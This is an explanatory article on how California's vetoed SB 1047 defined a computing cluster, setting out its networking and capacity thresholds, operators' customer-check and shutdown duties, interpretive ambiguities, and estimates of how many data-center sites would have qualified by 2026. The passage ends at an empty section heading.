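# How California's SB 1047 defined a computing cluster

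## The definition and the duties attached to it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. His office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described its aim as "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for developers of such models. Most of the bill concerned these developers, who would have had to write a safety protocol before training, assess the finished model, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon. A much shorter part concerned the operators of the machines used for training, and the bill therefore defined how large a group of machines had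 to be to count. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. It never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve the model's outputs. This takes far too much arithmetic for one chip, so developers split the work across thousands of chips in racks of servers. The chips have to exchange partial results continually, so a slow network leaves them idle. The machines' speed is the number of arithmetic operations they can do each second (OP/s), and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes.

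SB 1047 used a rate of 10^20 operations per second to define a computing cluster and a total of 10^26 operations to help define the models it regulated. Running at its full rate, a cluster of the minimum size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they don't reach the full rate. A group of machines a tenth as fast can reach the same total in ten times as long.

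### The wording

Section 22602(d) of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a computing cluster in the enrolled text, the version that the California Legislature sent to the governor. The one-sentence definition begins with "a set of machines", so a cluster is a group of machines rather than a building or a company, and one company could run several clusters.

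The machines must be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second". "Transitively" means a chain of links is enough. If machine A is linked to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same set even if no cable directly connects them.

The set must also reach 10^20 OP/s or more in "theoretical maximum computing capacity", and either integer or floating-point operations count. Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers with a movable decimal point. "Theoretical maximum" most naturally means the peak rate that a chip's maker advertises, multiplied by the number of chips. The Legislature did not specify a precision (the number of bits a chip uses for each number), although chips perform more operations per second when they use fewer bits.

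Last, the definition requires a set of machines that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". A site that only runs finished models for the public would still meet this requirement if its chips and network could also train one.

Almost every phrase of the definition came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large models and large computing clusters, and Section 4.2(b) set the sizes at which reporting began. Wiener's first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), followed that section closely, and the enrolled bill departed from it slightly more.

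| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | SB 1047 as introduced (February 2024) | SB 1047 as enrolled (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | no condition | no condition |
| Networking | over 100 gigabits per second | over "100 gigabits" | over 100 gigabits per second |
| Capacity | 10^20 OP/s | 10^20 OP/s | at least 10^20 OP/s |
| Link to training | capacity "for training AI" | capacity "for training artificial intelligence" | machines that "can be used for training" |
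| Main duty | reports to the federal government | customer checks and a public price list | customer checks |

The California text never included the co-location phrase, so machines in separate buildings could count together if the links between them were fast enough. Under the order and the February draft, the 10^20 figure measured capacity for training, which left room for dispute over how much of a mixed site's hardware to count. The enrolled wording instead treats training as a yes-or-no property of the machines and counts their whole capacity. The February draft also mistakenly omitted "per second" after "100 gigabits", giving an amount of data rather than a speed. Wiener had corrected both points by March 20. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) reproduced the definition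 in its final form.

The figures in the order were provisional. They applied until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions, which the Secretary was also to keep up to date. SB 1047 would have written the figures into statute. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the number of operations that makes a covered model, but only another act of the Legislature could have changed the 10^20 OP/s or the 100 gigabits per second.

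The order required any company that acquired or possessed a large enough group of machines to report this to the government, along with the machines' location and total computing power. SB 1047 had no such requirement, so an operator could have run a computing cluster for years without notifying the state. The operator's duties began only when it had certain customers.

### What an operator would have had to do

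Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the customer checks were meant to help prevent misuse of AI by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". They were modeled on the know-your-customer rule in banking, which requires a bank to establish who its clients are. Section 22604 of the enrolled bill required operators to have written policies and procedures for a series of steps.

The steps applied once a customer used enough computing power "to train a covered model". Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. The term also included an existing covered model fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The trigger depended on how much computing a customer used, regardless of purpose, so a drug company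 simulating proteins could have set it off without training a model.

In June 2024, few customers, if any, could have reached the 10^26 threshold by training a model. In its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models then at roughly a tenth of that threshold.

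Once a customer reached that level, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose. It also had to record the means and source of payment, including the card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address, and the email address and telephone contact it used to verify the customer's identity. The bill called this person a "prospective customer", which suggests that the Legislature expected operators to collect the information before the work began, even though the duty was triggered by a customer already using the machines.

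The operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer returned for another job of that size, the operator first had to validate the earlier information and repeat the assessment. It also had to keep the Internet Protocol addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) the customer used to access or administer the machines, with the date and time of each access. The operator had to keep records of all these actions for seven years, and the state Attorney General could ask to see them.

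Section 22604 did not require an operator to act on learning that a customer planned to train a covered model. The operator did not have to refuse the job or alert the state. Training such a model was lawful, and the customer would have had the developer's duties set out elsewhere in the bill. The operator's records would have been useful mainly after the training, to an investigator who wanted to know who had trained a model and where.

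The last step differed from the earlier ones because it concerned control over the machines. The operator had to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown of any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The section required this capability but did not list the circumstances for using it. The Assembly committee explained in June that its amendments let developers and operators build the capability into the hardware rather than the model. This answered a complaint from open-source developers, who feared that they would have to put a kill switch in software that anyone could download.

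The section also required operators to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. It let them limit the personal data they gathered, for instance by having a corporate customer supply company contact details instead of an employee's.

Only the Attorney General could sue. An operator faced a civil penalty of at most $50,000 for a first violation of Section 22604 and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A customer buying enough computing to train a new covered model would spend more than $100 million at market prices, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would be less than 0.05 percent of the sale. Reaching the cap would take about a hundred related violations. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, damages and legal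 fees, and for a large cloud company an injunction might well have mattered more than the fine.

### Who fell outside

Section 22604 applied to "a person that operates a computing cluster", and the bill's definition of a person ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Government bodies were therefore not persons under the bill. A state university with a large enough machine would not have had to make the customer checks required of a private university with the same machine. National laboratories are less clear because private contractors run several of them for the federal government, and a court might have treated the contractor as the operator.

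AI developers often own the machines on which they train. Such a company, if it had no customers, would have met the definition but had almost nothing to do under Section 22604, because it had nobody to check. The duties of a developer would still have applied to it in full. Earlier drafts of the bill excluded "a computing cluster" from the definition of a developer. In its June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether OpenAI could therefore escape the developer's duties by buying a cluster and using it only to train its own next model. The committee's amendments closed this gap by defining a developer as whoever performs the training.

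Smaller customers, such as a startup renting a few hundred chips for a month, would also have triggered no checks, however large the computing cluster was. The Legislature left "customer" and "operates" undefined, so it is unclear how the section would have treated a company that leases a site to a sister company, or a landlord who supplies the building and power while a tenant supplies the chips.

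The definition does not mention any location, so, read literally, it covers a computing cluster in Texas or Norway. The courts would have had to decide how far California could enforce the duties against an operator with no presence in the state.

### How the duties changed in 2024

The California Legislature's version history lists ten amended texts of SB 1047 between March 20 and August 22, 2024. The wording of the computing cluster definition stayed the same from the first of these to the enrolled bill, but the wording of the duties attached to it changed.

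The February draft required an operator to find out whether a customer meant to use the machines to "deploy" a covered model, that is, to put a finished model to work. Oddly, this duty was triggered by an amount of computing sufficient to *train* one. A customer planning to train a dangerous model on the operator's machines and run it elsewhere could have truthfully answered no. The Assembly committee fixed the mismatch in June by replacing "deploy" with "train."

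The same amendments replaced a yearly check on each customer with a check before each repeated use. Earlier drafts had also required a capability to shut down "in the event of an emergency", without specifying what would be shut down. The June text specified the resources the customer was using.

The Legislature made larger cuts in August. As late as July 3, the bill still required every operator of a computing cluster to publish a uniform price list for access and to avoid unlawful discrimination in its prices. Wiener had defended this as protection for startups against the big cloud companies. The price list requirement applied to anyone who sold access to a cluster that met the definition, regardless of who the customers were. Once the Legislature removed it, meeting the definition had little effect on its own, because nearly all the remaining duties depended on a customer large enough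 to train a covered model.

The penalties shrank in the same month. The July text set the same scale for developers and operators: up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. Since a newly trained covered model cost at least $100 million, an operator's first violation could have brought a penalty of $10 million or more, about two hundred times the later figure. But the old scale suited operators poorly, because an operator might neglect its checks on a customer who never trained a covered model, leaving no training cost on which to base a penalty.

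### After the veto

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting required by Executive Order 14110 quarterly. The bureau had not issued a final version when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but did not regulate computing clusters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in 34 numbered points in its analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). They deal with developers' published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections,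 and none places a duty on the operator of a computing cluster. Hardware appears only in a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud service for researchers that was also in SB 1047. The committee also listed the concessions Wiener had made to opponents since its previous vote on SB 53. Customer checks are not among them, so they had probably been dropped before bargaining over that bill began. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also places its duties on the developers of frontier models, not on cluster operators.

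## What the networking and capacity tests measure

SB 1047 counted a group of machines as a computing cluster only if it passed both a networking test and a capacity test. Each test set a numerical threshold that can be read in more than one way when applied to a real data center. The smallest qualifying group built from NVIDIA's H100, the most common AI training chip of 2024, had about 25,000 chips on one reading of the capacity test and about 101,000 on another.

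### The networking test

A link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second would take 6.4 seconds to copy the full 80-gigabyte memory of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Links between chips in the same server are much faster, and NVIDIA advertises 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's. But these faster links connect only a small number of chips. Even a rack that joins 72 of NVIDIA's newer chips this way has, at its highest advertised computing rate, less than 1.5 percent of the capacity SB 1047 required. Any group of machines near the threshold therefore depends on the slower network between servers or racks.

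The Legislature did not specify whether the 100 gigabits per second applied to each link, each server or each chip. In the text of the bill, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, the figure follows the words "data center networking of over". NVIDIA's standard eight-chip H100 server easily passes whether the speed is measured per server or per chip. NVIDIA lists the server's networking bandwidth as 0.8 terabytes per second, or 6,400 gigabits. That figure apparently adds traffic in both directions, so the server can send about 3,200 gigabits per second, or 400 per chip.

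Suppose the same server had a cheaper network of four 100-gigabit links. Its total would be 400 gigabits per second, so it would pass if the figure applied to the whole server. It would fail if the figure applied to each chip, whose share would be 50, or to each link, which would run at exactly 100 and not "over" 100. The most natural reading is probably that the figure applies to each link, since the phrase describes the connections between machines. Network equipment comes in standard speeds such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 gigabits per second, so under that reading the slowest link to pass in practice would run at 200.

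Newer hardware exceeds the bill's networking threshold. NVIDIA's GB300 racks provide 800 gigabits per second of networking for each chip, eight times that threshold.

An operator could still have stayed outside the definition by installing slow links. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 systems, warn that a poor network can lower utilisation (the share of theoretical capacity a training run achieves) and make training take longer. They add that owners can easily replace the network, usually for about 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost. Such an upgrade could have brought an exempt group of machines under the definition without adding any chips.

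### Where one computing cluster ends

If 400-gigabit cables join servers A, B and C in a chain, all three belong to the same set. If the operator replaces the cable between B and C with a 100-gigabit one, only A and B remain in the set.

The same reasoning applies to whole buildings. If three buildings each have a capacity of 4 × 10^19 OP/s, they have 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s together, enough for a computing cluster. If the only link to one of them is too slow, the other two have a combined 8 × 10^19 OP/s, and the operator has no computing cluster.

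The definition does not require a link's capacity to grow with the number of machines it joins. Read literally, it would treat two campuses of 50,000 chips each as one set if a single 400-gigabit-per-second fiber connected them. If all the chips on one campus used that fiber at once, each would get 8 megabits per second, one fifty-thousandth of what each chip gets in the H100 server described above. Ordinary training methods would be too slow to be practical at that speed. On this reading, a cloud company with fast lines between its campuses might operate one computing cluster that spans several continents.

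An operator could have argued that "data center networking" means the network inside a data center, not a long-distance line. The Attorney General could have replied that the Legislature left out the executive order's requirement of a single data center. Pilz and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained models across multiple campuses.

Pilz and colleagues faced the same problem when they had to decide what to count as one AI supercomputer. They considered four boundaries:

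- a single building
- a single campus
- a fixed distance, such as two or five miles
- no distance limit, so that any system able to train large models counts as one

They chose the campus as the geographic limit. A building boundary would have split up machines that work together, and they did not know most systems' locations precisely enough to measure distances. Having no geographic limit would have required details of network design that owners almost never publish. SB 1047's wording comes closest to that option, but it sets a minimum link speed instead of relying on a judgment about what the system can do. The lack of public data matters less for a legal definition because an operator knows its own network, though it would still have kept outsiders from checking who was covered.

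Zettascale10, a system that Oracle (2025) announced in October 2025, shows what effect each boundary would have. It is designed to connect up to 800,000 NVIDIA chips in multiple data centers within a two-kilometer radius, over a network that supports speeds of 400 and 800 gigabits per second. The first such system is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is working with OpenAI. Oracle's *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* places it on one large campus, while heise's *Zettascale10*, a German technology news article, describes several campuses.

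Oracle's (2025) fact sheet on the Abilene campus lists eight buildings on 1,100 acres. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* gives a target of 450,000 chips there, of which Oracle had delivered at least 131,000 by the end of August 2026. At the target, the buildings would hold an average of about 56,000 chips each, enough for each to be a computing cluster by itself, even on the strictest count of capacity below. Drawing the boundary around the whole campus would instead give one computing cluster, or several if heise's description is right.

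With a fixed distance limit, the result depends on the distance chosen. Two buildings in a circle of two-kilometer radius can be four kilometers apart, or about 2.5 miles. A five-mile limit would include all of Zettascale10, but a two-mile limit could separate buildings at opposite edges. With no limit, the cluster would also include any other Oracle site on a fast enough line.

Oracle would have operated a computing cluster under all four boundaries, so for a system this large the choice of boundary affects only how many clusters Oracle operates. When the separate parts are too small to qualify, the boundary determines whether there is a computing cluster at all. For example, two linked sites with 7 × 10^19 OP/s each would qualify only if counted together.

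### The capacity test

A cluster's theoretical capacity is the combined peak rate of its chips. Real training falls short of that rate, by an amount that depends partly on software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite its higher theoretical rate. SB 1047's test doesn't account for such differences, which makes it easier to apply. But chipmakers advertise several peak rates for the same chip, and the Legislature did not specify which one to use.

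Precision is one reason for the different rates. A computer can store pi as 3.14159265 or, using less memory, as 3.1. On AI chips, halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak rate. An H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion OP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and now seem to be moving to 8-bit, although they rarely publish which precision they use. The researchers therefore tracked growth at 16-bit but used the highest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit rates to decide which systems were large enough to include.

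Sparsity doubles many of the advertised rates again. AI models contain many numbers that are zero or can be set to zero with little harm, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Since the A100, the H100's predecessor, NVIDIA's chips can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, which NVIDIA says doubles throughput. Without that pattern in the data, the chip runs at its ordinary, or dense, rate. The H100's advertised 8-bit rate of 3,958 trillion OP/s assumes sparsity. According to documentation from the University of Tübingen, which runs H100s, the dense rates are half the advertised ones.

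The third convention is how to count the basic step of AI arithmetic, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this step as two operations. Counting it as one would halve every peak rate and double the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 OP/s.

The table uses the industry's convention and gives the approximate number of chips needed at each rate. The rates come from NVIDIA's A100 datasheet, the H100 page already cited, and NVIDIA's specifications for its newer chips. The B200, the H100's successor, has two rows because its peak rate depends on the system around it. The B200 datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) implies 4.5 quadrillion OP/s per chip at dense 8-bit in an eight-chip server. NVIDIA rates the chip at 5 quadrillion in the larger GB200 rack.

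| Chip | Dense 16-bit | Dense 8-bit | Sparse 8-bit | Dense 4-bit | Sparse 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | 160,000 | 80,100 | 80,100 | 40,100 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 25,300 | none listed | none listed |
| B200 in eight-chip servers | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 5,600 |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 5,000 |

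The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit rates are for integers only. A rack of 72 GB300s, by contrast, does 720 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second but only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations. The definition accepts "integer or floating-point" operations, so the higher rate would presumably count for each chip.

Oracle's advertising shows how much the choice of rate matters. The company gives Zettascale10 a peak of 16 zettaflops, or 1.6 × 10^22 OP/s, which is 160 times the threshold. heise points out that this figure adds up 4-bit rates of 20 quadrillion OP/s per chip, and NVIDIA's specifications show that those rates assume sparsity. At dense 16-bit rates, the system's 800,000 chips would reach 20 times the threshold.

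The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the highest advertised rate, even if few training runs could use it. The phrase "for training" in Wiener's February draft would have helped an operator argue that 4-bit or sparse rates should not count, but the enrolled wording made that argument harder. A court might still have been unwilling to count a rate with no bearing on training, given the bill's purpose.

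### Borderline cases

A group of 100,000 H100s has a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 OP/s at dense 16-bit precision, about 1 percent below the threshold. At dense 8-bit precision, it has almost twice the required capacity. The choice of precision matters because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known group of AI chips was about this size at the end of 2024, three months after the veto. If capacity is measured at 16-bit precision, that group might not have been a computing cluster under the bill.

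Meta built two groups of 24,576 H100s each, according to the State of AI Report. Each group has a capacity of 9.7 × 10^19 OP/s at the sparse 8-bit rate, the highest NVIDIA lists for the chip, so neither passes the capacity test alone. If fast links joined them, the pair would have 1.9 × 10^20 OP/s at that rate and would pass. Without sparsity, the pair would have 9.7 × 10^19 OP/s and would fail.

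The result is less certain at a site in Norway that the cloud company CoreWeave uses. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the site has 20,096 B200s, assuming that CoreWeave leases all 42 megawatts of a new building. At the GB200 rack's dense 8-bit rate, those chips have a capacity of 1.005 × 10^20 OP/s, and the site passes the capacity test with 96 chips to spare. At the eight-chip server's rate, they have only 9.0 × 10^19 OP/s, and the site fails. If the chip count is even half a percent too high, the site fails at both rates.

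In Melbourne, the Australian company Firmus has announced 18,400 GB300s, and Epoch AI estimates that the site began operating in August 2026. Its capacity is 9.2 × 10^19 operations per second with dense 8-bit arithmetic, 8 percent below the bill's threshold of 10^20. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2.8 × 10^20 even without sparsity, and CoreWeave's site also passes comfortably at 4-bit. Whether 4-bit rates should count is debatable. NVIDIA promotes the GB200's 4-bit formats mainly for running finished models and attributes the GB200's faster training to 8-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues treated only 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats as relevant to AI in the years they studied. But under a literal reading of "theoretical maximum", both sites would be computing clusters.

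### The Commerce Department's version

On September 11, 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, the Commerce Department proposed its rule for reports under Biden's order. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) specified some details that the California Legislature had left open. It required a capacity greater than 10^20 OP/s "for AI training, without sparsity", and a note explained that a multiply-add counts as two operations. It also raised the networking threshold to more than 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded 200-gigabit links but not the 400-gigabit links common in H100 systems.

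Without sparsity, the smallest qualifying group of H100s would have had about 50,500 chips instead of 25,300, and Meta's two groups would have failed even if combined. But the department did not specify a precision, so a group of 100,000 H100s would have failed at 16-bit and passed at 8-bit. The words "for AI training" at least gave operators a basis for objecting to 4-bit rates. The department also did not say whether the networking figure applied to a link, a server or a chip. It dropped the order's single-data-center condition, so its definition had the same boundary problem as California's.

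The department invited comments on these thresholds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) replied in October that computing use could be calculated in various ways, and asked for consistent guidance on measuring and reporting it. It suggested drawing on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. The Forum's brief concerned the computing used in training, so it was more relevant to the 10^26 threshold for models than to the peak rate of a group of machines. Epoch AI later used a more precise rule for peak rate, multiplying each chip's highest dense rate at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision by the number of chips. Under that rule, SB 1047's cluster threshold would have been about 50,500 H100s.

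## How many clusters would have qualified

The counts below use dense 8-bit operations, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 H100-equivalents (that many H100s, or other hardware with the same combined rate). Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts each site's hardware the same way. At 16-bit precision, the threshold roughly doubles to 101,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer sites pass. Counting 4-bit operations adds a few sites with newer chips but makes little difference to the counts for 2024, because NVIDIA lists no 4-bit rate for the H100.

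### From the executive order to the veto

In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It had sent a mandatory survey to likely developers of large models that January. The estimate covered companies, each of which may run several clusters, and the department gave no separate figure for clusters. The proposed rule used a stricter networking test than California's and covered only American companies and people in the United States. The department expected the number of companies to grow over the next few years unless it raised the thresholds.

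The table counts the sites above the threshold on six dates, using Epoch AI's later estimates of operating capacity over time at 72 sites. Epoch AI's researchers use satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate when each building began operating and how much computing capacity it holds. The counts are lower bounds because the 72 sites exclude those with the largest planned capacity, above about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. The 16-bit column uses double the threshold, which is a rough conversion because the ratio between the two rates varies by chip.

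| Date | Sites above the threshold, 8-bit | Sites above the threshold, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 (Biden's order) | 0 | 0 |
| February 7, 2024 (bill introduced) | 0 | 0 |
| September 29, 2024 (veto) | 4 | 0 |
| December 31, 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| December 31, 2025 | 31 | 21 |
| September 4, 2026 | 58 | 43 |

When Biden signed the order, the largest of these sites was Microsoft's Project Osmium in Iowa, with about 40,600 H100-equivalents, or 80 percent of the threshold. It was still the largest when Wiener introduced the bill.

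The best-known system above the threshold at the time of the veto was Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. Construction began in late April 2024. By August 11, xAI was training on 25,000 H100s there, and by September 2 it had 100,000 online. Colossus therefore reached the threshold at about the time the Legislature passed the bill.

The other three sites were less well known:

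- Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 100,600 H100-equivalents in three buildings. Epoch AI estimates that this took some 447,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, most of them much slower than an H100.
- Google's site in New Albany, Ohio, had about 73,800 in two buildings, the second of which opened on September 13.
- A site near Richmond, Virginia, run by the data center company QTS, had about 67,700 in two converted buildings. It had been the first of the 72 to pass the threshold, in June. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips.

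Of the four, only Colossus had a building that would have passed alone, assuming that buildings which opened together were the same size. If the buildings at the other three sites were connected by slow links, Colossus was the only computing cluster among the 72 sites when the bill was vetoed. At 16-bit precision, even Colossus and Papillion fall about 1 percent short, but the likely error in the Papillion estimate is much larger than that.

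Four more sites passed in the three months after the veto. The first, in Manassas, Virginia, opened on about October 1, two days after the veto. Another, which Meta uses in Hillsboro, Oregon, had about 123,800 H100-equivalents by November and is the only site in the 16-bit column for 2024. Its total is higher than the roughly 100,000 H100s in the largest known group of chips at the end of that year, but it is spread over four buildings that may not share a network.

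### The count in 2026

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites. The five largest each had at least 15 times the capacity that SB 1047 required.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 29 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 16 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 15 |
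| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 |

The figure for Abilene may be partly a forecast, because it matches a September projection that the last four of the site's eight buildings would open around November 1. In late July those buildings had roofs but were still being fitted out. The first four alone would have about 509,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the threshold.

The 72 sites in the earlier table do not include Colossus 2 or New Carlisle. Adding these two to the 58 that had passed by September gives at least 60 sites above the threshold in late 2026. At 16-bit precision, the total including both is at least 45. At dense 4-bit rates, it would be at least 65, because five smaller sites with NVIDIA's newer chips would also pass, including the one in Melbourne.

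None of the 60 sites is in California, so the bill would have affected them only if it applied outside the state. Six are abroad, in Norway, Britain, Indonesia, Malaysia and China, and the rest are in other American states.

About a dozen of the 60 depend on projected opening dates. In Kansas City, for example, Google's first building was nearly complete in an image from April 2026, and Epoch AI assumed it would open in August. Leaving out these sites would lower the count to about 48.

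### Errors in both directions

The main reason to think the count is too low is that Epoch AI knows of only some of the world's AI hardware. By comparing its database with estimates of chip sales, Epoch AI calculates that it covered 46 percent of global AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Dividing 60 by 0.46 gives about 130 qualifying sites, but this assumes that the missing capacity is in sites of similar size. Much of it may be in smaller sites, which are harder to find.

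Some of those smaller sites would still qualify. By Epoch AI's estimates, a site needs about 70 megawatts for its computing equipment to pass the threshold with H100s, and only 42 with B200s. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, so it could miss some that qualify.

Another reason the 2024 count is probably low is that Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before that year, so an older site with enough chips could be missing. Its coverage is also better in the United States than elsewhere.

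However, a site is not necessarily a computing cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings into one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. It notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together", and the database does not record link speeds.

Of the 58 sites above the threshold in September 2026, about 46 have at least one building that would pass on its own, again assuming that buildings that opened together are the same size. The other 12 pass only if fast links join some of their buildings. Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, for instance, has about 214,000 H100-equivalents in five buildings, or roughly 43,000 in each. Even a building that is large enough could contain several separate networks, although a company that wants to train large models has good reason to connect its chips.

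Fast links between sites would also reduce the number of clusters by merging several into one. Epoch AI lists Fairwater Atlanta as part of Microsoft's AI WAN, a network that connects the Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin. If those links are fast enough, the two sites would be one computing cluster on a literal reading of the bill. The 60 sites could therefore contain fewer than 60 clusters even if all their hardware met the definition.

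Errors in the capacity estimates matter less. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from its cooling equipment, then infers the type and number of chips from the power and the owner's known purchases. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could have wrongly included only five of the 58 sites and wrongly excluded four others just below the threshold. A wrong guess about the type of chip could cause a larger error, but most of the 58 have more than twice the required capacity.

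### Which operators had outside customers

The know-your-customer duties applied only to operators with a large enough customer. Epoch AI lists no outside customer at any of the four sites that were above the threshold when Newsom vetoed the bill. It names Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, as a possible user of the two Google sites, and xAI had built Colossus for its own models. The operators might therefore have had no customers to check at that time, although Google sells cloud computing and Epoch AI does not know who used the Richmond site.

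The 60 sites of 2026 have at least 12 owners. Google has 17 of the sites, Meta 14, CoreWeave six, Amazon five, Microsoft four, and Oracle and SpaceXAI two each. Five other companies have one each, and the owners of the remaining five are undisclosed. The number of known companies is still within the Commerce Department's range of zero to 15, although the number of sites has grown.

Meta appears to use all 14 of its sites itself, so it would have met the definition many times over with almost no operator's duties. At eight other sites, Epoch AI identifies an outside customer as confirmed or likely:

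| Site | Owner | Outside customer |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (the original Colossus) | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI (likely) |
| Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | OpenAI (likely) |
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | OpenAI (likely) |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Nebius | Microsoft (likely) |
| Lake Mariner, New York | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) |

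Eight is almost certainly too low. CoreWeave's business is renting out chips, so its other five sites presumably have customers too. Epoch AI suggests, without much evidence, that OpenAI is a customer at each of those five and Anthropic at three Amazon sites. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell computing to the public, but they usually don't disclose how much of each site they rent out. If every site except Meta's 14 had a large enough customer, the total would be 46.

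An operator could have acquired these duties without building anything, as in the case of Colossus 1. In May 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 276,000 H100-equivalents. At its full theoretical rate, the site could perform the 10^26 operations of a covered model in about 51 hours, although real training would take longer. SB 1047 would have required SpaceXAI to carry out the customer checks on Anthropic.

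### The growth of the largest systems

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's newer figures suggest that growth has since been faster. When the bill was vetoed, the largest of the 72 sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. About 26 months later, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000, which works out to growth by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At the earlier rate, the largest site would have reached about 730,000.

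This comparison depends heavily on one very large site. If the end point is Abilene, the second-largest site, growth is about 2.9 times a year, or less if Abilene's last four buildings were not yet running. Pilz and colleagues also measured individual supercomputers, while Epoch AI's newer figures cover sites that may contain more than one.

Faster chips also let smaller sites qualify. Microsoft is expected to use 30,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300, at a site in Narvik, Norway. Epoch AI projects that the site will open at the end of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, about 5,700 of these chips, drawing 18 megawatts, would be enough for a computing cluster.

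## Whether the threshold picks out the right operators

The customer checks in SB 1047 make sense only if dangerous models need very large training runs, those runs need clusters about as large as the bill's threshold, operators can tell which customers are carrying them out, and the bill's figures stay suitable as chips and training methods improve. In public, Wiener argued mainly for the first of these, the link between size and danger. The other three are inferred from the text of the bill.

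### Training size and danger

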